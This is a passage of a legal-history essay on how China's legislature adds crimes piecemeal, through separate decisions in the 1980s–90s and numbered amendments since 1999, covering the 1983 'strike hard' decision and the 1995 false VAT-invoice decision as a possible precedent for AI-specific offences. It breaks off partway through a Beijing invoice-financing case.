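# China's piecemeal criminal-law amendments as a precedent for adding AI offences

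## How a new crime enters Chinese law

A criminal code is a single statute that defines crimes, sets the punishment for each, and gives general rules that apply to all of them, such as those on age, intent and attempt. China adopted its first, the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China (the Criminal Law, or the code), in 1979, rewrote it in 1997 and has amended it many times since. According to Shizhou Wang's 2010 lecture *On Development of Criminal Law in the People's Republic of China*, courts before 1979 used Communist Party policy, government regulations, a few regulations from the early 1950s on crimes such as counter-revolution and corruption, and the 22nd draft of a code that the legislature had circulated for comment but never passed.

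China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets in full once a year. A smaller body, the NPC Standing Committee, legislates between sessions and has added most new crimes, apart from those added when the criminal code was rewritten in 1997. Between 1981 and 1998 it put new crimes in texts separate from the code. The NPC moved nearly all of those crimes into the code in 1997, and since 1999 the Standing Committee has written new ones straight into it. People now use artificial intelligence (AI) to clone voices for fraud and to fabricate sexual images of real people, and legislatures have to decide whether such acts should be separate crimes. China's practice of adding crimes one at a time is a possible precedent.

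### The code and its parts

The code has two main parts. The General Provisions set out the rules common to all offences. The Special Provisions set out the offences in ten chapters, arranged mostly by the interest harmed, such as national security, the market economy, personal rights or property. The 1997 revision expanded the code from 192 articles to 452. It also raised the number of offences to more than 410, over 150 of them new, according to the criminal-law scholar Gao Mingxuan (高, *1997年中国新刑法典について*, "On China's New Criminal Code of 1997", 1998 Tokyo lecture).

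Many rules in the general part apply automatically to a new offence, including those that make a person liable for attempting a crime or helping someone else commit it. But under Article 15 of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (official English text, 2020), a careless person is criminally liable only where the law so provides, and under Article 30 a company is liable only for acts that the law defines as crimes an entity can commit. A drafter who wanted an AI crime to cover a careless engineer, or the firm that built the system, would have to write that in.

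### Where the text of a new crime can go

A separate criminal law is a decision, or a set of supplementary provisions, that creates or changes crimes in a text outside the code. The Standing Committee passed about two dozen between 1981 and 1995. By Wang's account, they introduced criminal liability for companies, raised the maximum penalty for some existing crimes to death, and altered several of the general rules. A lawyer in 1995 had to read the code together with all the later texts that modified it. According to NPC Observer, a website that tracks the Chinese legislature, statutes in the form of decisions have fallen out of use since the 1990s. The last one that created a crime dates from December 1998.

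A numbered amendment changes the wording of the code itself. The Standing Committee gives an inserted article the preceding article's number plus a suffix, so later articles keep their numbers. In English, for example, Article 17a comes between Articles 17 and 18. The Standing Committee adopted the first such amendment in December 1999 and the twelfth on 29 December 2023, the date on the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2023)* (2023).

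Statutes on other subjects can contain criminal clauses. Gao counts about 90 such statutes between the two codes, with more than 130 criminal clauses, in areas including trademarks, patents, food hygiene and forests. The clauses made offenders liable "in accordance with" or "in comparison with" a provision of the criminal code. The second phrase was troubling because it let courts apply the code to conduct it did not mention. The 1997 drafters rewrote these clauses as articles of the code. Modern clauses usually provide only that conduct amounting to a crime brings criminal liability under the law, so the reader has to check the code to find out whether the conduct is a crime.

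The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecuting authority, issue judicial interpretations, which are binding general rules on how to apply an article of law. Neither body needs a pending case to issue one. An interpretation may refine a crime but not create one. Under Article 119 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), it must address specific provisions and keep to their purpose, principles and meaning. If a provision needs further clarification, or circumstances have changed since it was enacted, the court or the procuratorate must either ask the Standing Committee to interpret the law or propose a change to it.

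The Standing Committee's interpretations have the force of law, and reinterpreting an existing term can come close to adding a crime. In 2005 it declared that the provisions protecting cultural relics also cover fossils of scientific value from ancient humans and vertebrates. This extended the relic offences to people who had handled only fossils, without any amendment to the law. Wang counts nine such interpretations of criminal law by April 2010, compared with seven numbered amendments.

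### Who may legislate on crime

Under Article 62 of the Constitution, only the full NPC may enact "basic" criminal laws (as translated in NPC Observer's *PRC Constitution (2018)* (2023)). Article 67 lets the Standing Committee supplement and amend them in part while the NPC is not in session, so long as it does not contravene their basic principles. Since the NPC holds one session a year, the Standing Committee can act for most of the year. No court enforces the "in part" and "basic principles" limits. The Standing Committee itself interprets both the Constitution and the laws, and only the NPC can annul its acts.

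Only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can create a crime. Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves crimes and their punishments to statutes. Article 12 lets the legislature delegate some reserved subjects to the State Council, the central government, for a limited time, but expressly excludes crime. Provinces and cities may not legislate on reserved subjects either. A ministry or province that wants some misuse of AI punished as a crime therefore has to get a bill before the Standing Committee. The State Council, the supreme court, the procuratorate and any ten Standing Committee members are among those who may submit one. Article 3 places all legislation under the leadership of the Communist Party.

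A bill normally goes through three readings at separate Standing Committee meetings. At the first, its sponsor explains it and members discuss it in groups. Before the second and third, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the draft and reports on the changes. After a meeting, the Standing Committee publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment, unless its Council of Chairpersons (the chairperson, the vice chairpersons and the secretary general) decides otherwise. Adoption requires a simple majority of all members, not just those present. The three readings typically span six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer. A 55-article amendment to the Criminal Procedure Law, the statute on investigation and trial, is now at the start of this process. It had its first reading on 2 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *人大常委会丨我国拟修改刑事诉讼法推进刑事法治建设* (孙 and 李, 2026).

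Under the exceptions in Article 33, two readings are enough if the parties concerned have broadly reached a consensus. One reading is enough if there is such a consensus and the bill is narrow or only amends an existing law. One is also enough in an emergency, an exception that the NPC added in March 2023 by 2,924 votes to 12, in a package of changes to the Legislation Law (NPC Observer, *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*). A numbered amendment amends an existing law, so it qualifies for a single reading whenever there is consensus. Article 33 does not specify who decides whether there is one. In effect, the Council of Chairpersons probably does, because it controls the agenda and asks for the final vote.

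There need not be any delay after the vote. The tenth amendment took effect on 4 November 2017, the day it passed.

### The legality principle and punishment by analogy

This process mattered less before 1997, when courts could punish harmful acts that no statute defined as crimes. Article 79 of the 1979 code allowed a court to convict someone of an act the code did not list by applying the most similar article, if the Supreme People's Court approved. Lawyers call this punishment by analogy. It suited a short code whose drafters knew they had left things out. Gao himself describes the 1979 text as conservative and crude, written by an inexperienced legislature.

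The legality principle, the opposite rule, bars punishment for an act that the law did not define as a crime when it was committed. The 1997 code adopted the principle as Article 3 and dropped the analogy provision, a change that scholars and practitioners had widely urged. Gao, who regarded the principle and the provision as contradictory in essence, argued that people should be able to learn in advance from a published law whether an act is a crime and how heavy the punishment will be.

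The principle also covers acts committed before a new crime exists. Under Article 12 of the code, the old law applies to those acts unless the new law is lighter. Chinese lawmakers had not always kept to this. Wang points to a 1982 decision that imposed heavier penalties for economic crime. It applied the old law to offenders who, before 1 May 1982, gave themselves up or confessed fully and informed on others. It deemed the rest to be still committing their crimes, and so applied the new penalties to what they had already done.

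Since 1997, criminal courts have been unable to convict someone for a new kind of harm that no article of the code covers. The legislature must first add an article, and that article will not apply to the person whose conduct prompted it. This is a large part of why the legislature keeps amending the code.

Prosecutors can also use catch-all offences, which are worded broadly enough to cover conduct their drafters did not list. A notorious example was "hooliganism" in the 1979 code, which covered group brawls, creating disturbances and humiliating women in public. After years of complaints that its limits were unclear, the 1997 drafters split it into narrower crimes. Whether new crimes are needed for AI misuse depends partly on how far such offences survive and how much of that misuse they can cover.

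### "Serious circumstances"

Many Chinese offences make an act criminal only "if the circumstances are serious", without defining serious. This reflects Article 13 of the code, under which an act is not a crime if the circumstances are manifestly minor and the harm is not serious. The police may still impose an administrative penalty, such as a fine or a short detention, for acts that are not serious enough to be crimes.

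Wang calls the boundary the "guilty line". His example is theft in Beijing, where the line in 2010 was 1,000 yuan, then about €100, and stealing less was only an administrative violation. He thought the line was too high. The police could decide to deprive people below it of their liberty, with no defence lawyer involved and no court unless they sued afterwards.

The same terms also determine how severe the punishment is. Under Article 151, smuggling weapons or counterfeit money carries at least seven years in prison. In the National People's Congress translation, "especially serious" circumstances raise the sentence to life, and "relatively minor" ones lower it to between three and seven years.

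The legislature occasionally writes numerical thresholds into the code. The heaviest penalties for drug trafficking, for instance, start at 1,000 grams of opium or 50 grams of heroin. More often it leaves the thresholds to judicial interpretation. Selling or illegally providing personal information is a crime only in serious circumstances, and in 2017 the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate set quantities that qualify. Fifty items are enough if they show a person's location or the content of their communications, while the threshold for most ordinary data is 5,000.

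This division of labour makes it easier to pass a new crime. The Standing Committee can agree on a short article and leave the hard question of where to set the threshold to the court and the procuratorate, which can answer it later and change the answer without another vote. Until they answer it, possibly for years, the crime exists but nobody outside the prosecuting authorities has much idea where it begins. This is in tension with Gao's argument for the legality principle, since advance notice of a crime is less useful if the threshold is set afterwards.

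### Two meanings of "comprehensive code"

A "comprehensive code" can mean either a criminal code that gathers all crimes in one place, which the NPC set out to produce in 1997, or a single AI statute with rules for developers, users and regulators. China has the criminal code but not the AI statute. In its March 2026 work report, the Standing Committee promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, the Global Times reported (陈, 陈 and colleagues (2026), *外媒关注中国高质量立法,今年将加强重点领域、新兴领域、涉外领域立法*).

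If a future AI Law followed current drafting practice, its criminal clause would only refer back to the Criminal Law, and any new crime would still need a numbered amendment to that law.

An AI-specific offence differs from an ordinary crime committed with AI because its definition mentions AI or AI-generated material. A law against publishing fabricated sexual images made with AI would create such an offence. A swindler who phones a victim in a cloned voice commits ordinary fraud, which can be defined without mentioning the voice.

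China's practice is a possible precedent for adding AI-specific offences one at a time, as particular harms appear, without first enacting a comprehensive AI statute. China has added crimes on many other subjects this way for more than four decades. But it has done so through a Standing Committee that sits throughout the year, can pass an amendment at a single meeting, and makes criminal law for the whole mainland at once. The harder question is how much China's record depends on these conditions, which many other countries lack.

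## The 1983 decision on serious crime

The Standing Committee's decision of 2 September 1983 on criminals who seriously endanger public security had three clauses. Clause 1 let courts sentence above the code's maximum, up to death, for six groups of crimes. Clause 2 created a new crime, teaching criminal methods. Clause 3 applied the decision to every case tried after promulgation, even if the act was committed earlier. Because this was a separate criminal law, the wording of the code did not change.

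### From Deng's talk to the vote

On 19 July 1983 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, spoke to senior officials of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Deng (1983) argued in *Crack Down On Crime* that crime had grown chiefly because the authorities had hesitated to act and had sentenced too lightly. He wanted every large and medium-sized city to run several campaigns over three years, starting with Beijing, and he wanted some offenders executed. His targets included gang members, human traffickers, brothel keepers, and habitual criminals who taught their skills to others while in reform through labour. The decision covers all of these groups in some form, and the last group is probably the reason for the new crime.

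The Standing Committee voted 45 days later, when the arrests and executions were already well under way. Schier (1983), in *Die Kampagne zur Bekämpfung der Gewaltkriminalität*, reconstructed the sequence from the Chinese press, foreign correspondents and the Hong Kong magazine Zhengming. Police in Beijing arrested more than 3,000 people within a few hours on the night of 6 to 7 August. The city executed 30 people on 23 August, and Tianjin executed 40 three days later, a week before the vote. Correspondents also reported that an internal Party document of late July had set nationwide targets of 50,000 arrests and 5,000 executions.

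It is less clear whether crime was still rising. China published no regular crime statistics, but according to an internal speech that Zhengming printed, the rate rose from 5.7 crimes per 10,000 people in 1978 to 9.1 in 1981. Officials then announced a fall of 15.9% for 1982. All these figures exclude the minor offences that the police dealt with themselves. Schier wondered why the leadership had turned to such harsh methods when its own figures were improving. Perhaps the figures were wrong, which would fit the removal of the minister of public security in June 1983. Or perhaps a few spectacular crimes, such as the hijacking of an airliner to South Korea and a series of murders by two brothers, had provoked a harsher reaction than anyone had planned.

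### Heavier penalties and a new crime

Schier printed a German translation of the decision and matched its items to articles of the 1979 code. The code already criminalised the six groups of offences in clause 1 and set a maximum sentence for each.

| Conduct listed in clause 1 | Heaviest sentence in the 1979 code |
|---|---|
| Leading a hooligan gang, hooliganism with lethal weapons, or especially dangerous hooliganism | 15 years |
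| Injuring someone seriously or fatally in odious circumstances, or injuring officials or citizens who report or arrest criminals | Life |
| Leading a gang that abducts and sells people, or especially serious cases of the same crime | 15 years |
| Illegally making, trading, moving, stealing or seizing guns, ammunition or explosives, in especially serious cases | Life |
| Organising reactionary secret societies or sects for counter-revolutionary ends | 15 years |
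| Luring, housing or forcing women into prostitution, in especially serious cases | 15 years |

The maximum penalty for all six became death. Murder, rape and robbery are not on the list because the code already allowed a death sentence for them.

The decision relied on phrases such as "especially serious" without defining them. *The Death Penalty and Legal Reform in the PRC*, a 1987 note in the Journal of Chinese Law, put the number of capital offences at about 15 in 1979 and at least 29 in 1985, but said the legislation was too loosely phrased for an exact count.

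Clause 2 made it an offence to teach others how to commit crimes. The sentence was up to five years in prison in ordinary cases, at least five in serious ones, and life imprisonment or death in especially serious ones. The code's general rules already covered anyone who urged or helped someone to commit a particular crime. The new offence also covered teachers who did neither, even if their pupils never used what they learned.

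### Acts already committed

Article 9 of the 1979 code, like today's law, applied the law in force at the time of the crime unless the new law was lighter. For the crimes covered by the 1983 decision, clause 3 replaced this rule with one based on the date of the trial.

A hypothetical defendant, Zhao, leads his gang in a street brawl on 12 March 1983. On 5 May he shows two acquaintances how to pick a lock, and they never try it. The police arrest him on 10 August and the court tries him on 20 September. Under Article 9 he would face up to 15 years for the brawl, the maximum for leading the gang in March. He would face nothing for the lesson, because no article of the code made it a crime in May, unless the court resorted to punishment by analogy. Under clause 3 the court can sentence him to death for the brawl and to prison for the lesson, although he did both before the decision existed.

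Luo Shuping (1996), a judge at Sichuan's high court, reported in *我国刑法时间效力的立法完善* ("Improving the Rules on When China's Criminal Law Applies") that legislators, courts and scholars all understood the clause this way. By his account, it covered anyone who had not yet been tried or whose judgment was not yet final. It even covered people already serving a final sentence, if an earlier crime came to light.

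The 1982 decision on economic crime raised the penalties for smuggling, drug trafficking, theft, bribery and other offences. The Standing Committee passed it on 8 March 1982, with effect from 1 April, but offenders who confessed by 1 May were still to be punished under the old, lighter law. Once the 1983 decision was issued, Zhao had no similar way to keep the old maximum.

Some scholars praised the 1982 deadline as a good application of the official policy of leniency for those who confess and severity for those who resist. Luo objected that letting a defendant's attitude decide which law applied would make enforcement arbitrary.

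Of the 24 separate criminal laws Luo counted by June 1995, only these two decisions addressed the question. The Supreme People's Court issued interpretations for eight of the other 22, and in nearly all of them it told courts to follow Article 9. The remaining 14 had no official guidance, and courts reached different conclusions. Guidance could also be improvised. On 4 September 1991 the Standing Committee passed decisions on trafficking in women and children and on prostitution. Within days a court in Wanxian, Sichuan, asked the provincial high court whether they applied to earlier acts. The high court answered by telephone on 12 September that Article 9 governed.

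### Faster trials and the "strike hard" campaign

On the same day as the main decision, the National People's Congress Standing Committee passed another on procedure. It covered people who faced the death penalty for murder, rape, robbery, causing explosions or other serious crimes against public security. If the main facts were clear, the evidence conclusive and "the popular indignation" exceedingly great, a court could ignore the rules that a defendant must receive the indictment at least seven days before the hearing and that summonses and notices must go out three days before. The time for appeal fell from ten days to three.

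Higher-court review of death sentences also became lighter. Normally the Supreme People's Court had to approve every death sentence. In June 1981 the National People's Congress Standing Committee had let provincial high courts approve death sentences for murder, robbery, rape, arson and similar crimes, but only until the end of 1983. On 2 September 1983 the Standing Committee amended the law on the courts so that the Supreme People's Court could keep delegating this power with no end date. The Supreme People's Court still had to approve death sentences in counter-revolutionary and corruption cases.

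These changes served the campaign known as *yanda*, or "strike hard", which ran from 1983 to 1986. Trevaskes (2002), in *Courts on the Campaign Path in China*, calls it the largest anti-crime campaign since the 1950s and the model for the campaigns of 1996 and 2001. Courts announced death sentences at rallies of several thousand people, and open trucks then carried the condemned through the streets.

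Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people the campaign killed, because officials released no totals. Schier found press reports of 630 executions in 24 cities between late August and mid-October 1983. He thought the real number was impossible even to estimate, because the Chinese media reported little and outsiders had information on only a few large cities. The Christian Science Monitor's *China, with one of world's lowest crime rates, extends crackdown* (1984) cited foreign observers who put the total at 5,000 to 10,000 by January 1984. The 1987 note reported estimates from 7,000 to 30,000 for 1983 to 1986.

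Some cases reached the foreign press. According to reports that Schier collected, Beijing executed 22-year-old Chen Yanjun on 23 August for attempted rape alone. Shanghai executed Liu Xinbao, a 41-year-old farmer, for a street fight with two women in which he pulled at their clothes. Schier regarded both as grave misjudgments and argued that targets for arrests and executions, together with shorter trials, made such errors more likely.

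### The case for the decision

Deng had answered the charge of inhumanity in advance by saying that protecting the overwhelming majority was "humanitarian in the true sense of the word". In November 1984 a police ministry spokesman told reporters, including one from the Christian Science Monitor, that the executions made up for earlier years in which the authorities had punished criminals poorly. In a country of a billion people, he said, "it is good to have some criminals executed so as to educate others". He also claimed that the crime rate had fallen from eight to five per 10,000 people. The decision was probably popular. Schier, who was critical of it, thought most people welcomed the harsh measures because robberies and rapes by gangs had frightened city residents.

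The other argument was that the code was new and incomplete. In his Tokyo lecture, Gao described the separate criminal laws as a response to urgent need, because the 1979 code had quickly fallen behind as economic crime and public disorder grew. That is a good defence of many separate laws but a weak one of the 1983 decision, because courts could already punish everything in clause 1, and only clause 2 filled a gap.

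Zeng (1991), in *论我国刑法指导思想* ("On the Guiding Ideas of China's Criminal Law"), wrote that the campaign's three phases had lowered the crime rate somewhat but had not clearly reduced the most serious cases. Crime then rose again, as did calls to strike hard.

### What critics said

Tifft (1985) argued in *Reflections on Capital Punishment and the 'Campaign Against Crime'* that the campaign had political motives beyond reducing serious crime. The 1987 note argued that punishing people quickly and severely worked against the fairness and predictability that most of the legal reforms since 1979 were meant to bring, though it did not oppose the death penalty as such.

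Chinese scholars focused on clause 3. Chen Zexian, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in *刑法修改中的罪刑法定问题* (1996) ("The Legality Principle in the Revision of the Criminal Law") that the 1982 and 1983 decisions plainly conflicted with Article 9. Luo compared such laws to punishing people without first teaching them, an old Chinese idiom for injustice.

Luo thought the Standing Committee could not depart from Article 9, because he counted the timing rule among the basic principles that Article 67 of the Constitution protects. He also relied on Article 89 of the 1979 code, which applied the code's general part to "other laws and decrees" that carried criminal penalties, unless "other laws" provided otherwise. Luo read "laws" here to mean statutes of the full NPC, which would make the Standing Committee's decisions decrees that could not create exceptions. Other scholars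 read "other laws" to include separate criminal laws.

Luo's argument from Article 67 applies only to the 1983 decision, because the article dates from December 1982 and the Standing Committee passed the economic-crime decision that March. But the same Constitution gave the Standing Committee power to make laws as well as decrees, which weakens Luo's reading of Article 89 for the 1983 decision.

Chen did not conclude that the decisions were void. He pointed out that even if the new code adopted the legality principle, that principle barred applying the code retroactively to condemn earlier legislation. In a Japanese version of his paper, he was milder still and attributed the two decisions to special historical conditions.

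In 2006 the Party adopted a policy of balancing leniency with severity. Sun Wanhuai (2014), in *宽严相济刑事政策应回归为司法政策* ("The Policy of Balancing Leniency and Severity Should Return to Being a Judicial Policy"), describes the policy as a correction of the earlier overemphasis on striking hard.

### What became of the decision

Parts of the decision lapsed early. After the 1991 decision on prostitution, the Supreme People's Court and the procuratorate told courts to stop citing the corresponding item of the 1983 decision. Luo agreed with the result but thought only the legislature could repeal a provision. The shortened appeal period ended on 1 January 1997. Provincial high courts kept their power to approve death sentences until the Supreme People's Court took it back in 2007.

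The National People's Congress repealed both the 1982 and the 1983 decisions when it rewrote the code in 1997. It kept death as a possible sentence for intentional injury, gun offences and trafficking in women and children, but wrote it into the articles on those crimes. The new code has no equivalent of clause 3, since it restored the old rule on timing.

By 1996 judicial interpretations had divided hooliganism, the old code's catch-all offence, into 19 types. Chen's 1996 paper proposed replacing it with four separate offences, and the 1997 code did much the same. The four offences that replaced hooliganism, none of which carries the death penalty, are fighting in crowds (Article 292), creating disturbances (Article 293), forcible indecency and the humiliation of women (Article 237), and organising group sex (Article 301).

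Teaching criminal methods is still a crime, under Article 295. The 1997 drafters kept its three levels of punishment, including death in especially serious cases. The eighth amendment, in 2011, reduced the maximum to life imprisonment.

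## The 1995 tax-invoice decision and its absorption into the 1997 code

On 30 October 1995 the Standing Committee passed a decision against false tax invoices, which took effect the same day. Within two years its offences were part of the new criminal code. The main one, issuing false value-added tax (VAT) invoices, remains in the code with its 1995 definition, and Chinese courts have disagreed about its scope ever since.

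### How an invoice became worth buying

A company collects VAT from its customers and pays it to the state after subtracting the VAT it has paid its suppliers. To subtract that VAT, it normally needs a special VAT invoice from each supplier. The invoice is proof that the sale took place and that someone has paid the tax on it, as the lawyers Jiang Dongni, Yuan Shiye and Shen Jing (2023) explain in *虚开增值税发票风险及防范* ("False VAT Invoices: Risks and Prevention").

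Suppose a factory has charged its customers 900,000 yuan in VAT and paid its suppliers 500,000, so it owes the state 400,000. It then buys an invoice for steel that nobody delivered, showing another 300,000 yuan in VAT, which cuts its bill to 100,000. A dealer can charge a good fee for such an invoice. The invoice is false either way, but the state loses money only if the dealer never pays the VAT on the imaginary sale.

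For a long time an invoice was only a record of a sale. Lan Xueyou (2025), a criminal-law scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explains in *虚开增值税专用发票罪新解* ("A New Interpretation of the Crime of Falsely Issuing Special VAT Invoices") that buyers and sellers used to keep each other honest, because the seller needed the invoice for its accounts and the buyer needed it to make claims. Once invoices affected tax bills, both could gain from a false one. A restaurant, for example, could give a discount to diners who wanted no invoice and sell the unused invoice amounts to someone else. After China introduced its VAT system in 1994, cases of tax fraud with false special invoices appeared across the country.

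The 1979 code was of little help against false VAT invoices because it was drafted before China had VAT. Its tax offences were evasion, refusal to pay, and forging tickets, stamps and tax receipts, according to the lawyers Pu Hu and Sun Liwen in *虚开增值税专用发票罪实务主要争议与观点* ("Main Disputes and Views in Practice on the Crime of Falsely Issuing Special VAT Invoices"). A dealer in false invoices might have no tax of his own to evade and might forge nothing, since he could record a fictitious sale on a genuine form.

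### The offences of 1995

The decision by the National People's Congress Standing Committee had thirteen articles. The table matches its main offences with the articles of the 1997 code that incorporated them.

| Conduct | 1995 decision | 1997 code | Heaviest sentence in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing false special VAT invoices | Article 1 | Article 205 | Death |
| Issuing other false invoices to obtain tax deductions or export refunds | Article 5 | Article 205 | Death |
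| Forging special invoices, or selling forged ones | Article 2 | Article 206 | Death |
| Illegally selling special invoices | Article 3 | Article 207 | Life |
| Illegally buying special invoices | Article 4 | Article 208 | 5 years |
| Forging or illegally selling other invoices | Article 6 | Article 209 | Over 7 years |
| Stealing invoices, or obtaining them by deception | Article 7 | Article 210 | As for theft or fraud |
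| Serious neglect by tax officials who sell invoices or grant deductions and refunds | Article 9 | Article 405 | Over 5 years |

The sentence for false special invoices rose with the amount. The lowest band carried up to three years in prison and a fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan, and the highest carried ten years to life. Courts could impose the death penalty only if the offender had also defrauded the state of an exceptionally large sum, in extraordinarily serious circumstances, and caused it especially great losses.

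Article 1 defined the offence by listing four acts: issuing a false invoice for someone else, issuing one for oneself, having someone else issue one for oneself, and introducing people to each other so that one can be issued. The list makes clear who can be guilty, including middlemen, but not what makes an invoice false. It does not distinguish between an invoice for a sale that never happened, one that gives the wrong price for a real sale, and one that names the wrong seller for a real sale. Outside its death-penalty paragraph, Article 1 required neither an intention to cheat nor a loss of tax, whereas Article 5, on other kinds of invoice, required the purpose of fraudulently obtaining a deduction or refund.

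### Fifteen years of redrafting

When the Standing Committee passed the invoice decision, work on a new code was well advanced. Nomura Minoru and Zhang Ling (1998) reconstruct the drafting in *中華人民共和国新刑法(1997年)について* ("On the New Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China (1997)"). Officials began planning a revision in 1982 and finished a first text in December 1988. Work stopped after the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and a new group of practitioners and scholars resumed it in March 1994. By August 1995 the group had a draft of the general part and a compilation of articles for the special part. Between October 1996 and February 1997 the legislature's drafts went from 403 articles to 384 and then to 446, six fewer than the final text.

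The Standing Committee added the invoice offences in a single vote, but the legislature took 15 years to put the accumulated additions in order.

Wang Hanbin, a vice-chairman of the Standing Committee, told the full NPC on 6 March 1997 that the aim was a unified and fairly complete code. In the same speech, which Gao quotes, he said that a new kind of act should become a separate crime only after careful study. The legislature had planned some of the absorption from the start. When the Standing Committee adopted its 1981 regulations on crimes by soldiers, it said that they belonged in the code and would move there once the army had enough experience with them. Gao also reports that the procuratorate had been drafting a separate anti-corruption statute, which the code's drafters merged into its new chapter on embezzlement and bribery.

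By Nomura and Zhang's count, 178 of the 452 articles come from the old code, 128 come from the separate criminal laws, and 146 are new.

### Article 452 and its two annexes

The code's last article, Article 452, divides the old texts between two annexes at the end of the code. It repealed outright the 15 texts in Annex I, whose content the drafters had either moved into the code or no longer needed. These include the 1982 and 1983 decisions on economic crime and public security, and texts on smuggling, bribery, state secrets, protected wildlife, the national flag, ancient tombs, hijacking, trademarks, fake goods, copyright and company crime.

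Annex II names eight texts, on drugs, pornography, prostitution, trafficking in women and children, tax evasion, illegal border crossing, financial crime and VAT invoices. Article 452 kept only their administrative penalties and measures in force, and the code replaced their provisions on criminal liability.

A second list was necessary because the separate laws had mixed crimes with minor offences that the police handle alone. Under Article 11 of the invoice decision, the police could detain people for up to 15 days, and fine them up to 5,000 yuan, for forging, selling or buying special invoices in cases too minor to be crimes. Repealing the whole decision would have removed that power as well. Article 11 did not cover issuing a false special invoice, perhaps because the drafters regarded every instance of it as a crime.

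What remained of the invoice decision stayed in force until December 2025, when the Standing Committee declared it lapsed together with 103 other enactments. NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026) describes this as the committee's third comprehensive clean-up of the laws. Shen Chunyao (2025), head of the committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, listed the enactments in *关于法律清理工作情况和处理意见的报告* ("Report on the Clean-up of Laws and Proposed Handling"). He put the invoice decision and four others from Annex II among the texts that newer law had replaced, covered or absorbed. His list also included the June 1981 decision on approving death sentences.

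### Why the counts differ

The two annexes together list 23 separate criminal laws, the same number Nomura and Zhang give. Gao counted 25 for 1981 to 1995. Luo Shuping counted 24 but stopped in June 1995, before the invoice decision, so the two counts probably agree.

If so, both men included two texts that are in neither annex. One is almost certainly a decision of 23 June 1987 that gave China jurisdiction over crimes under the treaties it had joined, within the limits of its treaty obligations. The decision created no new crime, which is a reason to leave it out, but it extended the code's reach, and Gao treats it as the source of the new Article 9. Adding only this decision to the texts in the annexes gives a total of 24. The other text is harder to identify.

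Neither annex listed the 1987 decision, so Article 452 did not repeal it. It stayed on the books alongside Article 9 for 28 years, until the clean-up of December 2025.

Neither annex covers the more than 130 criminal clauses in other statutes.

### What the move repaired

Gao complained that the rules before 1997 were scattered and hard to grasp, and that some were unreasonable or did not fit together. Absorption into the 1997 code almost completely fixed the scattering, at least for crimes, and turned some improvised solutions into general rules.

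The separate laws served as trials for rules on company liability and fines that the 1997 code later adopted. The legislature introduced company liability in the Customs Law of 1987 and then wrote it into one separate law after another, including Article 10 of the invoice decision. The 1997 code has a general rule on crimes by organisations, and Nomura and Zhang count 103 articles that apply it to particular offences. The Standing Committee first set fixed minimum and maximum fines in its 1991 decision on prostitution. Its 1992 provisions on tax evasion were the first to set fines as a multiple of the money involved. The code's drafters used both methods throughout the chapter on economic crime. According to Gao, the number of offences punishable by a fine rose from 23 to 180.

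Wang Hanbin told the NPC that the state of public order and economic crime did not allow a reduction in the death penalty, and that the code would in principle neither extend nor reduce its use. Nomura and Zhang found the death penalty in 66 articles and criticised its frequent use for economic crimes. For invoice offences, it remained available under Articles 205 and 206, and under Article 208 for people who bought invoices and then committed the graver offences.

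### The 2011 amendment

The NPC Standing Committee's *Eighth Amendment to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2011) removed the death penalty from Articles 205 and 206 by deleting the second paragraph of each, which left life imprisonment as the maximum. It also added two lesser offences, each carrying up to seven years in prison. Article 205A punishes issuing other kinds of false invoice, if the circumstances are serious, and Article 210A punishes knowingly holding counterfeit invoices.

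Deleting the second paragraph of Article 205 had the side effect of removing the article's only requirement of an actual loss to the state. The remaining sentencing scale was based mainly on the amount of tax shown on the invoices, whether or not anyone had deducted it.

This made an old inconsistency more conspicuous. The 1997 drafters had put the invoice offences in the same section as tax evasion, which had come from the 1992 provisions, without making the penalties consistent. Lan points out that a person who issues false special invoices for a huge amount faces ten years to life even if the state loses nothing. Someone who causes a loss by evading tax, refusing to pay it or escaping the collection of arrears faces at most seven years. A tax evader can also avoid punishment by paying afterwards.

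### Must a false invoice cheat the state?

Read literally, Article 205 punishes anyone who issues a special invoice that does not match a real transaction. Lawyers call this a conduct crime because the act alone is enough for guilt, whatever its purpose or result. This reading leaves prosecutors little to prove, but it can cover people who never meant to take money from the state.

Many scholars have therefore read an extra condition into the article, and Lan sets out the main versions. Chen Xingliang of Peking University requires the purpose of obtaining tax by fraud. Others require a risk of loss, or both that purpose and a risk of loss. Zhang Mingkai requires an actual loss for the completed crime and would treat a mere risk of loss as an attempt.

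In a common case, company A buys goods cheaply from small traders who cannot issue special invoices, and pays company B to issue them instead. The goods are real and the fee covers the tax due, but the name on the invoice is wrong. In 1996 the Supreme People's Court classed this as false issuing. In 2015 its research office took the opposite view of people who did real business under another firm's name, did not intend to claim a fraudulent deduction, and caused the state no loss of VAT. Luo Xinyi (2024), in *虚开增值税专用发票罪的疑难问题研究* ("Difficult Problems in the Crime of Falsely Issuing Special VAT Invoices"), reads the court's decision in the case of Zhang Mouqiang as a break with the conduct-crime view. Even so, Lan found the older approach in another case, published in a 2020 casebook edited by Beijing's First Intermediate Court. The reasoning there required the names on the invoice to match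 the parties to the sale.

The Supreme People's Court and the national procuratorate have also given contradictory advice on tax officials who helped companies by issuing invoices for high amounts and collecting too little tax. The court advised in 2001 that this was misconduct in office, not the invoice offence. The procuratorate's research office advised in 2004 that it was the invoice offence.

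Two courts reached very different conclusions on the same facts in a financing case from Beijing. A manager surnamed Zhao ran a construction company and controlled a second firm, Hehui Weiye. In August 2010 the construction company won a project but was short of cash. It signed a contract to buy steel from a large state-owned enterprise and paid with a bill, which the enterprise cashed at a bank on its own credit. The enterprise then bought steel, on paper, from Hehui Weiye for more than 120 million yuan. Hehui Weiye issued invoices for the sum and passed the money to the construction company. No steel changed hands, and the arrangement was in effect a loan. Hehui Weiye owed VAT on the fictitious sale, so Zhao paid other companies 4.75 million yuan for invoices to offset it.

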